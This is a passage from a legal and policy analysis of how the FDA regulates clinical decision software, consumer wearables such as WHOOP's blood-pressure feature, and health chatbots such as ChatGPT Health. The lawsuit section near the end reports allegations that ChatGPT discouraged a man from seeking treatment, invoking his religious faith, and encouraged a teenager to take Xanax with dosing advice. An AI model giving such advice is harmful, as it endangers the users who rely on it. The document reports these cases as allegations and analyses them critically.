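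This safeguard fails if the doctor does not use it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions, can lead a doctor to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because the software raised no alert. The FDA expects the bias to be worse in emergencies, when doctors have little time to consider anything else. Yet the legal test is whether the developer intends the software to enable a review, not whether doctors carry one out. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can carry out such a review. A developer could therefore satisfy the fourth criterion with clear documentation, even if most doctors never open it.

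The FDA's evidence on this point is thin. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) points out that the agency cites a single paper, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004, and that doctors routinely make urgent decisions. The criticism of the citation is fair, but the cited paper's age does not show that doctors now question software more carefully.

### The 2022 and 2026 guidance

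The FDA has changed its position on these criteria more than once. In drafts up to 2019, it proposed to leave much low-risk decision software alone. Its final guidance of September 2022 dropped that proposal and interpreted the criteria more strictly, as Baumhardt, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) describe in *The Incredible Shrinking Exemption*. An industry group petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance in early 2023, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *FDA relaxes oversight of general wellness devices, CDS software*. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) names the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee as another critic. On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced the guidance without publishing a draft or asking for comments.

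| Criterion | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | Repeated measurements of a signal count as a pattern and disqualify the software | Same rule, but occasional readings, such as vital signs at clinic visits, generally do not count as a pattern |
| 2. Medical information | Information that professionals normally discuss with each other or with patients | Also less usual information, if well-accepted sources support its relevance to care |
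| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Single answers, risk scores and time-critical uses fail | A single answer still fails, but the FDA will not enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Some risk scores get the same treatment |
| 4. Independent review | Detailed disclosure of the software's logic, data and validation | A similar list, with the amount of detail suited to the user. Time-critical uses fail here too |

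The third row contains the most important change. In 2022 the FDA reasoned that doctors are more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than the first item on a list (Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) reproduces the text). It also treated any risk score for a specific disease as a diagnostic output, which disqualified the software. Baumhardt and colleagues objected that a risk score can plausibly "support" a doctor's decision, which is all that part of the law requires.

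King & Spalding's *FDA Updates General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Guidance Documents* (2026) explains that the 2026 guidance omits the argument about single answers but keeps the one about time pressure. The guidance gives no reason to think doctors have become better at questioning a single answer.

The FDA made this change through enforcement discretion, its announced choice not to apply the rules to products that may legally fall under them. Software that gives one answer still fails the third criterion, so it is still legally a device. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note that developers get the same result as if the software qualified, but the FDA can withdraw its discretion. A developer that relies on it has much less security than Uber got from Proposition 22, which is hard to amend.

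Lawyers disagree about how much the new guidance matters. Cooley calls the updates incremental, and Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* says they are not wholesale revisions. King & Spalding, however, sees a new path to market for many kinds of risk-prediction software. Most of the text stayed the same, but the few sentences on single answers and risk scores determine whether a large group of products needs review.

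### One heart-risk score, two time limits

The FDA illustrates its new policy with software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack. The software uses the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a protein linked to heart strain, and a doctor considers the result. The FDA does not intend to require review of this software. The same software would need FDA review if it predicted an event within the next 24 hours, or if it used genetic variants whose relevance to the prediction is not established.

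The time limit follows from the fourth criterion. A doctor planning treatment over several years has time to look up the studies behind a score and order another test, but one whose patient may have a heart attack tonight probably doesn't. For the same reason, the FDA still treats software that raises an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device, even though a professional receives the alarm.

Gonzalez and Newberger point out that the FDA does not say where the boundary lies between 24 hours and several years. Another example narrows the gap. The FDA will not require review of software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. A developer can still choose a convenient time frame within the remaining gap. Suppose software gives a patient with chest pain a 40% risk of a heart attack within 30 days. The doctor will act at once, just as they would on a 24-hour prediction.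 If the developer sells the software to emergency departments, the FDA can use that as evidence of a time-critical purpose. That purpose is harder to prove if the developer sells the software for routine check-ups and hospitals start using it in emergencies on their own.

Long-term scores can also do harm, because a wrongly low score may leave someone without treatment for years. The doctor has time to catch the mistake but little reason to look for one when the score is reassuring. Gonzalez and Newberger generally think the FDA has been too strict with low-risk software, but they worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

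### WHOOP's blood-pressure feature

WHOOP, based in Boston, sells screenless fitness bands by subscription. In May 2025 it introduced Blood Pressure Insights, which gives users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. MedTech Dive reports that the software calculates the estimate from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. Users first have to calibrate it with an ordinary blood-pressure cuff.

WHOOP discussed the feature with FDA officials on 15 and 27 May and followed up with a letter on 2 June. It argued that it did not intend the feature to diagnose or treat disease. It also relied on a separate part of the Cures Act that excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is "unrelated to" diagnosis or treatment. WHOOP told the officials it would keep selling the feature.

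On 14 July the FDA replied with its *Warning Letter* (2025). It argued mainly that a blood-pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that WHOOP's disclaimers could not outweigh this. It pointed out that the app displayed the estimate on a green, yellow and orange gauge, and that WHOOP's website promised "medical-grade health & performance insights". The FDA had also cleared other blood-pressure monitors as devices even though their labels did not mention diagnosis, and it had evidence that some people were using WHOOP's feature to monitor their hypertension.

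The FDA also denied that the feature was low risk. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a falsely low estimate can reassure someone who needs treatment. A doctor who later measures a high value may attribute it to nerves, because some people's blood pressure rises in a clinic. The earlier low estimates would seem to confirm this, and the patient could go untreated until a stroke or heart attack.

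In the letter, the FDA threatened seizure, an injunction and fines. In August, WHOOP said it would not disable the feature, according to Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025). Will Ahmed, its chief executive, said on television that the FDA was on the wrong side of the law and that WHOOP's members overwhelmingly supported the fight. Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, adds that the company appealed to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, whose department includes the FDA. Kennedy had told a House committee in June that he wanted all Americans to use wearables. WHOOP kept selling the feature for the rest of the year, and the FDA did not go to court to stop it.

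On 6 January 2026, the same day as the decision-software guidance, the agency issued FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also without public comment. Under the new policy, a sensor that estimates blood pressure can be a wellness product if the maker intends it only for wellness and meets six conditions:

- The sensor is not invasive or implanted.
- Its technology poses no safety risk that calls for specific controls.
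- The maker does not intend it for diagnosing or treating disease.
- The maker does not offer it as a substitute for an authorised device.
- It does not prompt specific medical action.
- It does not show values that resemble clinical ones unless someone has validated them.

One of the FDA's examples is a wristband, much like WHOOP's, that measures sleep, pulse and blood pressure to assess "activity and recovery".

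The company's own testing can count as validation, and the FDA does not check it before the product goes on sale. Six months earlier, the agency had described in detail how a wrong estimate could lead to a stroke. The new guidance does not address that concern. It treats the measurement as low risk if the maker validates the values and makes no medical claims, but a wrong number can reassure a person with hypertension even without such claims.

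The conditions also give a company that wants to avoid review a reason to tell its customers less, which may make the product less useful to the people most at risk. A wellness app is allowed to tell a user that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but not to call the reading abnormal or mention hypertension. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people.

The dispute ended in June 2026 with the FDA's *Closeout Letter* (2026). The agency said it did not intend to enforce device law against the feature "as modified", citing the new guidance and changes WHOOP had made. According to Karow, the company had stopped describing the feature as medical-grade. A WHOOP spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had also adjusted the boundaries on the dial so that users would not mistake them for clinical categories. The letter does not cover future changes, and the FDA did not concede that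 the original version had been legal.

### Was the warning letter legally weak?

Three days after the warning letter, lawyers who advise device companies attacked its reasoning. In *Blood Pressure Rising*, Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger (2025) argued that the FDA had long classified products by what their makers claim, and that a test based on "inherent association" with disease would turn many wellness products into devices. Fitness watches, for example, have warned users about unusually high or low heart rates for years without FDA oversight. The FDA also has separate categories for pulse oximeters (which measure blood oxygen) sold for sport or wellness. The same oximeter needs clearance if its maker intends it for a hospital. Karow adds that bathroom scales would be devices too under the FDA's reasoning, because weight is associated with obesity.

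These examples seriously weaken the FDA's broadest argument, but the agency had others. Karow, who also finds the "inherent association" theory a stretch, thinks the phrase "medical-grade" did WHOOP the most damage. She adds that WHOOP sold the feature only in its most expensive subscription, alongside features the FDA had cleared as medical devices. The regulation on intended use explicitly allows the FDA to consider this sort of evidence.

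WHOOP's legal argument also had a weakness. The Cures Act's wellness exclusion covers only software that is "unrelated to" diagnosis, which is a stricter condition than not being intended for diagnosis. An estimate of systolic and diastolic pressure is hard to call unrelated to diagnosing hypertension, since doctors diagnose it from those two numbers. A court might therefore have rejected the FDA's general theory and still ruled for the agency on the facts, but the FDA changed its policy before any court had to decide.

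### Defiance or deregulation

WHOOP refused to withdraw its product, made the dispute public and got the policy it wanted. This looks like successful regulatory entrepreneurship against a federal agency, where the theory predicts the strategy is hardest to carry out. Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop* says the agency "reversed course". The wristband example suggests that officials had WHOOP's case in mind when they wrote the guidance.

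But much of what the FDA did that winter had little to do with WHOOP. In December 2025 it announced a pilot programme that lets makers of some digital devices for conditions such as diabetes and depression ask to skip premarket authorisation while they collect data for a later application. In January it relaxed the rules for decision software, which industry had opposed since 2022. A day later it withdrew another piece of guidance, on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner, presented the changes as a way to promote innovation in AI. If companies do not claim that their products are medical-grade, he said, "let's let the market decide". Kennedy had also supported wearables before the warning letter.

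The administration did not act as one, however. The FDA's device centre sent the warning letter less than a month after Kennedy's testimony, and the same official signed that letter and the one that closed the case. Karow admits having wrongly expected the precedent of cleared blood-pressure products to outweigh WHOOP's lobbying.

Most likely, the administration's politics led the FDA to relax its wellness policy, and WHOOP's dispute put blood pressure on the list. If WHOOP had removed the feature in July 2025, the FDA would probably still have relaxed the policy, but it might not have included an example that fits WHOOP's product so well. Internal FDA records could settle the question, but they are not public. By defying the FDA, WHOOP clearly kept the feature on sale until the policy changed, though this could have hurt the company badly under an administration willing to ask a court for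 an injunction.

### Founders who avoid the FDA, and companies that don't

Smaller companies may avoid review more quietly than WHOOP, which argued its case in public. For *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence*, Winecoff and Watkins (2022) interviewed 23 entrepreneurs from 20 early-stage American AI startups. Seven worked in healthcare and five in fitness and wellness. Most of those who discussed the FDA found its process expensive or legally burdensome, and one called it "a whole monster". According to Winecoff and Watkins, this view led some founders to look for regulatory gray areas or loopholes, and to seek credibility by publishing their results in journals or white papers instead.

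Most of the founders endorsed privacy law, and those who criticised the FDA still thought users needed protection from harmful products. They disagreed about whether the FDA's standards were too high. One founder, whose product was meant to confirm that a test result was normal, said approval would have required it to do better than humanly possible. Her company eventually switched to a more profitable product that she considered less useful to society. Another thought the FDA asked for relatively little data but that providing it was expensive. A third would have sought approval as soon as possible if it were cheaper, because the company's model already performed well. For founders like these, cheaper approval might lead them to submit more products for review than tougher enforcement would.

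The study shows that some founders think this way, but not how many. Winecoff and Watkins found participants through online groups, direct messages and their own contacts, and later sought out startups that could tell them more about the FDA and other pressures. They name only five founders who criticised the process, and they neither count those who used loopholes nor describe the loopholes. The interviews also took place before the FDA's strict guidance of September 2022 and before chatbots became popular.

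Software "scribes", which transcribe a conversation between doctor and patient and summarise it for the medical record, are a more recent gray area. Companies sell them without device approval, and Ong and colleagues conclude that a scribe would not count as a device in the United States, though it probably would in Britain. They worry that a scribe has to interpret the conversation. If it invents a symptom or leaves one out, the next doctor may rely on the error without knowing that software introduced it. They suggest that stricter enforcement may be necessary.

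Other companies accept FDA review even for products that resemble WHOOP's. Orrick's *Will FDA's Warning Letter to WHOOP Put a Chill on Wearables?* (2025) reports that Aktiia obtained 510(k) clearance in July 2025 to sell Hilo, a cuffless blood-pressure monitor, directly to consumers. Apple got clearance that September for a feature that notifies users of possible hypertension. According to nextpit, WHOOP itself went through FDA review for another of the same band's features, an electrocardiogram that detects an irregular heartbeat. The company was therefore able to go through review but chose not to for its blood-pressure feature.

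Clearance helps sell a product. One founder told Winecoff and Watkins that customers respond better to the FDA's stamp than to statistics. Clearance also lets a company name the disease its product detects, which the maker of a wellness product cannot do. But until 2026, companies that asked the FDA before selling a product could be worse off than those that did not. Gonzalez and Newberger say that small, cautious firms would ask about products similar to those large technology companies were already selling, and learn that theirs were devices. The new guidance should reduce that unfairness, but it also gives companies less reason to seek clearance. Aktiia now has to compete with wristbands that show the same two numbers but whose makers never had to prove to the FDA that the numbers were right.

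## Chatbots that answer health questions, 2022 to 2026

Device law depends on a product's intended use. A regulator can identify the function of a wristband that estimates blood pressure, but ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, can discuss blood pressure as well as draft speeches and fix spreadsheets. ChatGPT and a program sold for diagnosis could therefore give the same answer about chest pain, and only the second might need FDA review.

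The FDA's task is easier when a company states its product's purpose. In a paper for its advisers, the FDA described growing demand for "AI therapists" and treated them as a new kind of medical device, but noted that the general models underneath such products may not be devices. Many people use general chatbots instead of these specialised products. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, told the agency that people widely use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for mental health support, although their developers did not design them specifically for it. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues (2025) argue in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* that this everyday use complicates the notion of intended use.

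The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, but apparently none that uses generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. So either every chatbot that answers health questions falls outside device law, or some are unauthorised devices that the FDA is leaving alone.

### ChatGPT Health and its disclaimer

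OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (January 2026) reported that more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concerned healthcare. One in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asked about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million people did so every day. These totals include questions about insurance and billing, so they do not show how many people wanted a diagnosis. But OpenAI also wrote that Americans use AI for information when they first feel unwell. Use on this scale would make the product hard to withdraw, and OpenAI addressed the paper largely to policymakers, much as DraftKings had cited its customers to New York.

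That same month OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT where users can upload their medical records. OpenAI promised that it would help users understand test results, prepare for appointments and choose wellness strategies. It also said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", as quoted in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026).

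A few months earlier, OpenAI had revised its terms of use, which now prohibit using ChatGPT to provide "tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement, according to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life Sues OpenAI Unlicensed Law Practice* (2026). The clause most naturally covers someone who uses ChatGPT to advise others. It is less clear how it applies to someone who uploads their own blood test and asks what is wrong.

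At launch, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the European Union, Switzerland or Britain, and its announcement did not explain why. Medical device law is one possible reason, because the EU puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in a class that needs outside review before sale. But EU law also judges a product's purpose mainly by what the maker says in its labels, instructions and advertising, so a disclaimer may carry more weight there than in the United States. Privacy law is at least as likely a reason, because European rules restrict the processing of health data and ChatGPT Health depends on medical records. Ordinary ChatGPT already answered health questions in Europe. The new product added a health label and a place to store records, and each brings its own legal risk.

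### Use and design as evidence of a medical purpose

In the Petrie-Flom essay, Quincy Martin, a student fellow at the centre, and Alex Peile, a Harvard law student, argue that OpenAI's disclaimer does not keep ChatGPT Health out of device law, because the FDA can look beyond a maker's own statements. OpenAI knows that people ask ChatGPT about their health, and some will describe a lingering cough to ChatGPT Health to avoid the cost of seeing a doctor. If OpenAI could block such requests and chooses not to, Martin and Peile reason, diagnosis is part of the design. One function with a medical purpose is enough to give the FDA authority, even if other functions only promote a healthy lifestyle.

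The argument depends heavily on the missing guardrail, which is its weakest part. A medical encyclopedia doesn't stop readers from diagnosing themselves either, but failing to prevent a use is different from intending it. Martin and Peile's comparison of ChatGPT Health with a website such as WebMD is more convincing. ChatGPT Health tailors its answers to the user's own records, so the user has more reason to treat the answers as a judgment about their case.

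OpenAI's publicity may be better evidence than anything it left out of the product. The January paper describes Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue, but when Santoso typed in the symptoms, ChatGPT warned of a possible hypertensive crisis and stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, went to hospital and later recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. In ordinary language, ChatGPT had suggested a diagnosis, and OpenAI offered this as a reason to welcome the technology. The story could be used against OpenAI, much as the FDA used the phrase "medical-grade" against WHOOP. But a court might give it less weight than an advertisement, because it concerns ordinary ChatGPT and appeared in a policy paper.

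OpenAI replies that ChatGPT supports medical care and is not designed to replace a healthcare provider. This defence works better against a charge of practising medicine than against a claim under device law, since a home pregnancy test is a medical device even though it only informs its user and replaces no doctor.

The FDA's past practice gives OpenAI a stronger defence. For years the agency has chosen not to enforce device rules against apps that take a checklist of common symptoms, list possible conditions and advise the user when to see a doctor. ChatGPT Health can do something similar for far more conditions, using the person's own records. Applying the policy to ChatGPT Health would extend it a long way, though not absurdly.

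### Audits of disclaimers and device-like answers

Researchers have tried to settle part of this dispute by testing what the models write. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked 17 language models 500 common medical questions, three times each. They counted a disclaimer only if the model explicitly said that it was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 0.97% for those released in 2025.

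The comparison is rough because the 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2025 figure averages four. But OpenAI's models alone also show a decline, from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4 and 0% for GPT-4.5. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo used disclaimers unevenly, including one in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can quickly hurt someone.

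Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the share of responses with disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second number is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 27% of mammograms, 69% of X-rays and 26% of skin photographs. The average for the four 2025 models would therefore be about 10% even if the other three gave none.

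Weissman and colleagues tested the legal boundary more directly in *Unregulated Large Language Models Produce Medical Device-Like Output* (2025). They instructed GPT-4 and Llama 3 to follow the FDA's criteria for decision software that is not a device, then described patients who needed advice. Both models still readily gave device-like advice. This is less surprising for the scenarios that were emergencies, because the FDA treats almost any specific, time-critical recommendation as device output.

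The most recent audit has a narrower subject, mental health, but a much larger sample. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, wrote 19 case descriptions and presented each from the point of view of a clinician, a family member and the patient. They asked five questions about each case, such as whether the model would recommend any medication, and repeated every question three times for 41 models from eight developers:

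19 cases × 3 points of view × 5 questions × 3 repeats × 41 models = 35,055 answers

About 85% of the answers recommended consulting a professional, while only 11% stated that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to advise. Sharma and colleagues chose not to count referrals to a doctor, so their near-zero figure for 2025 does not mean that chatbots had stopped urging caution. The 85% is probably somewhat high. Flathers and colleagues used another AI model to classify the answers, and in a sample that people also checked, the model found referrals in 85% of answers and the people found them in 74%.

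Twenty-one of the 41 models included disclaimers in fewer than 2% of answers, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in about nine out of ten. Flathers and colleagues saw no clear pattern by developer or generation, so their audit does not confirm the steady decline in the earlier study. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models almost never included disclaimers, but they told nearly every patient to consult a professional.

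The models also changed their advice according to who seemed to be asking. When they mentioned antipsychotic drugs for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they gave a dose in 80 of 211 answers to clinicians but only 4 of 82 to patients and relatives. When asked an open question about treating binge-eating disorder, they recommended lisdexamfetamine, the only drug the FDA has approved for the condition, in 92% of answers to clinicians and 18% of answers to patients. This caution may prevent some misuse, but it also keeps patients from hearing about a standard treatment. The "clinician" in the audit was only a message written in the style of a medical chart, so the caution does not amount to a check on credentials. The decision-software exemption applies to software for professionals, and a general-purpose chatbot usually cannot verify whether its user is one.

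### What an answer proves about intent

Device law depends on what a product's maker intends it to do. A model trained on a large part of the internet will interpret symptoms or draft a lease whether or not its developer intended it to, because its training text contained many examples of both. The results from Weissman and colleagues show that the models can do a regulated device's work, which matters for safety, but they do not by themselves show that OpenAI or Meta, which developed Llama, offered a device.

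A chatbot's health answers are better evidence of a medical purpose when the developer knows about them and works on them. In 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by 262 doctors. A company that measures and improves its model's medical answers expects customers to ask for them. But if regulators treated such tests as proof of a medical purpose, the safest legal course for a developer would be to stop testing. A sensible rule would give more weight to how a company sells its product than to how carefully the company tests it.

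Disclaimers are weak evidence, whether present or missing. The FDA gave little weight to WHOOP's, and a company that omits one only loses something to cite in its defence. Both counts of disclaimers relied on the developers' programming interfaces, so they missed notices in the consumer apps, such as ChatGPT's standing reminder that it can make mistakes. Notices may not protect users anyway. Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that telling people they are talking to an AI does not stop them from becoming attached to it, and points to growing evidence that such labels can deepen their trust.

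### Access and benefit

Many people ask chatbots about their health when no doctor is available. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. If clinics open only on weekdays, that is close to the share of the week when they are closed (123 of 168 hours, or 73%). People are asleep for many of those hours, so evening and weekend use must be heavy, but that is probably true of most apps.

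OpenAI also counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from American "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. But its breakdown by state, for what it describes as a sample month, adds up to only about 555,000. Unless that month was very unusual, OpenAI mislabeled the period for one of the two figures, and the true weekly count could be roughly a quarter of the published one. Message counts measure demand for advice but don't show whether the advice helped.

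The best outcome data in OpenAI's policy papers concern a chatbot that encouraged people to take medicine to prevent HIV. *Keeping Patients First* (2026) describes a study of more than 155,000 eligible adults, in which patients who used the chatbot started the medicine at three times the rate of those who did not. It also reports that attendance at appointments rose from 54% to 66% and that 80% of the chatbot's users came from racial and ethnic minorities. The comparison probably exaggerates the chatbot's effect, since people who choose to use a chatbot about HIV prevention may already be more interested in prevention. The chatbot gave standardised information and reminders but did not interpret symptoms, so the result provides little evidence about the riskier uses of ChatGPT.

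A randomised study of those riskier uses was less encouraging. Bean and colleagues, in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025), gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the full description, the models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using whatever sources they liked. Users left out important details or did not follow good suggestions. The models dated from 2024 and newer ones may ask better questions, but a developer cannot show this with medical exam scores.

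### What OpenAI asked of regulators

In its January paper, OpenAI asked the FDA for a clear route to market for AI medical devices that consumers use themselves. The agency usually reviews devices one disease at a time, and OpenAI feared having to supply data on every disease a model might discuss. OpenAI also asked for new guidance on when software that supports doctors is exempt from device law.

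By requesting a consumer route, OpenAI implicitly concedes that some consumer AI products are medical devices, whereas Uber initially claimed that transport rules did not apply to it at all. If OpenAI's disclaimer holds, ChatGPT Health needs no new law. The company would need one for a future product that openly offers to diagnose people, and for that product it fits the definition of a regulatory entrepreneur fairly well.

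OpenAI went further in *Keeping Patients First*, published in April. It proposed that:

- AI systems should not be allowed to present themselves as licensed clinicians.
- States should run regulatory sandboxes, which would relax some administrative or professional rules for a limited time under supervision, and regulators should be able to end an unsafe trial.
- The FDA should test general medical software on representative cases and monitor it after launch, without demanding separate evidence for every condition "where risk can be appropriately bounded".
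- Patients should have stronger rights to obtain their records and transfer them to AI tools, including data from pharmacies, laboratories and wearables.
- Doctors should not have to tell patients every time they use AI.

Advisory Board's *Around the nation* reported that experts said the proposals sounded reasonable but disproportionately benefited OpenAI. David Blumenthal, a Harvard health policy professor and former federal coordinator of health technology, said of OpenAI, "They're trying to have their cake and eat it too." He thought the company wanted to sound responsible while keeping markets open for its products.

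The criticism fits some proposals better than others. Easier access to records would help ChatGPT Health, but it would also help patients who want a second opinion or a new doctor. The ban on impersonation would barely affect OpenAI, since ChatGPT normally identifies itself as an AI. It would mainly restrict companies whose chatbots play characters. The ban also would not cover the advice a chatbot gives, so one that identified itself as an AI could still tell someone to double a dose.

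OpenAI's objection to testing disease by disease has merit. Nobody could run a separate trial for each of the thousands of conditions people ask about, and medical schools do not examine students that way either. But testing only a sample of conditions leaves gaps, and monitoring after launch detects a serious error only after patients have encountered it.

### The FDA's two axes

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In its announcement, the FDA (2026) connected the paper to the Trump administration's aim of using AI to bring medical products to market faster. The paper says that it is not guidance, changes no policy, and does not address whether the agency already has the legal power to do what it discusses.

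The FDA proposes to judge the risk of each function of a product on two axes: how independently the software acts, and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* lists the four steps of the first axis. The examples below, which are not the FDA's, involve a hypothetical patient whose blood test shows high potassium, a condition that can disturb the heart's rhythm.

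| Step | What the software might do |
|---|---|
| Non-directive | Explain what potassium does and that the result is above the normal range |
| Action-directing | Tell the patient to stop taking a blood-pressure drug and repeat the test today |
| Action-taking with professional supervision | Prepare an order for a new test, which a doctor approves |
| Fully autonomous | Change the prescription without asking anyone |

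A pilot in Utah already lets AI renew some prescriptions, so the last row is plausible. But the first row can be dangerous too. If the software wrongly describes the result as harmless, a patient with a failing heart may stay at home, even though the software gave no instruction. The law firm WSGR notes that the FDA takes this into account by treating information as riskier when the user cannot tell whether it is correct. The same output may therefore rank as riskier when it goes to a patient than to a specialist.

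The FDA also observes that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive. Even the U.S. Chamber of Commerce agrees, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). If the agency adopts this view as policy, referrals like those in most of the answers Flathers and colleagues collected would not lower a chatbot's position on the first axis.

The FDA is considering evaluating devices somewhat as hospitals and licensing boards assess doctors. The developer would first run standard tests of the finished product, covering safety, clinical skill and whether performance holds up in different conditions. It would then confirm the results in realistic use and keep monitoring the product after sale. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for stronger monitoring afterward. It also asks whether a device should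 sometimes be compared with the care a patient would otherwise get, which may be none. This matters because a chatbot that performs worse than a good doctor could still help someone who cannot see one.

Much of this resembles what OpenAI had requested in April, but that does not show that OpenAI persuaded the FDA. The agency's advisory committee had discussed generative AI in November 2024 and again a year later. Any company with a broad medical product would want a similar change, and FDA reviewers face the same practical problem.

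Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not explain which generative AI functions are devices. For ChatGPT Health, that is the most important question. OpenAI can learn from the paper how the FDA might examine its product if it is a device, but not whether it is one. Formal policy may take a long time. Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the main guidance years later. Until then, a company that considers its chatbot a device has to prepare for a review whose standards do not yet exist, while one that calls its chatbot informational can keep selling it.

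### More than 500 comments

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, healthcare providers and device companies all wrote in.

Provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of their devices, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes the groups' lobbying. The groups have a financial interest in this, but also a fair argument. The exemption for decision software relies on a doctor to catch its mistakes, and a doctor who cannot see how a model reached its answer may be liable for those mistakes without a good way to check for them.

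The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include AI developers, device makers and hospitals, wants the FDA to decide whether each function is a device before applying the two axes. It also opposes any presumption that software for patients is riskier. In its example, a tool that gathers information for a future appointment is less dangerous than one that recommends an immediate dose change. That is reasonable when an appointment follows, but the patient is often the only person who reviews a consumer chatbot's advice.

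The Chamber also warns that if small differences in description lead to very different burdens, companies "may design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". This warning applies well beyond medicine. The Chamber proposes requirements that rise gradually with risk, which would reduce the incentive to redesign products that are already devices. The proposal would not help at the outer boundary of device law, the one OpenAI's disclaimer concerns, because a company there would still move from no review to full review in one step.

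MedTech Dive reports wider uncertainty about whether the FDA will use the exercise to deregulate, as it did with wellness products. Not every company would welcome deregulation. Sharif Vakili, whose company UpDoc uses AI to follow up with patients between visits, told the publication that without FDA leadership, companies would face a patchwork of rules or a reaction to bad actors.

### Lawsuits over unlicensed medicine

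Courts may have to classify these products before the FDA does. On 22 July 2026 Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Winters alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment for symptoms that preceded a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. He argues that ChatGPT went beyond providing information and practised medicine without a licence, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2026), which summarises a CBS News report. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* adds that the chatbot allegedly appealed to his religious faith.

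The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose, make a similar claim in another suit. According to Lindell's *Lawsuit Claims ChatGPT’s ‘Unlicensed Practice of Medicine’ Led to Teen’s Death*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a plant-based drug. They call the chatbot's dosing advice the unlicensed practice of medicine and also allege defective design, negligence and failure to warn. They argue that the answers violated OpenAI's own safety metrics, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. If that argument succeeds, plaintiffs could use a developer's internal tests against it in court even if the FDA never treats those tests as evidence of a medical purpose.

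The claims in both cases remain allegations. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* reports that the San Francisco court has joined Winters's suit with others in a coordinated proceeding called "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". Both cases, like Santoso's recovery, are individual incidents and don't show how often ChatGPT's advice helps or harms.

The licensing claim avoids some of the difficulties of device law because it depends on the activity performed, so OpenAI's stated purpose for the product matters less. An unlicensed person who diagnoses and prescribes cannot usually escape the law by saying they are not a doctor. Winters uses California's licensing law to support a negligence claim, on the theory that breaking a law meant to protect patients is itself careless. He would still have to show that the advice caused his injury. OpenAI can answer that software is not a person who could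 hold a licence, and that a user who reads general information and stays at home has made their own decision. The second answer is weaker if the chatbot responded to the user's specific symptoms.

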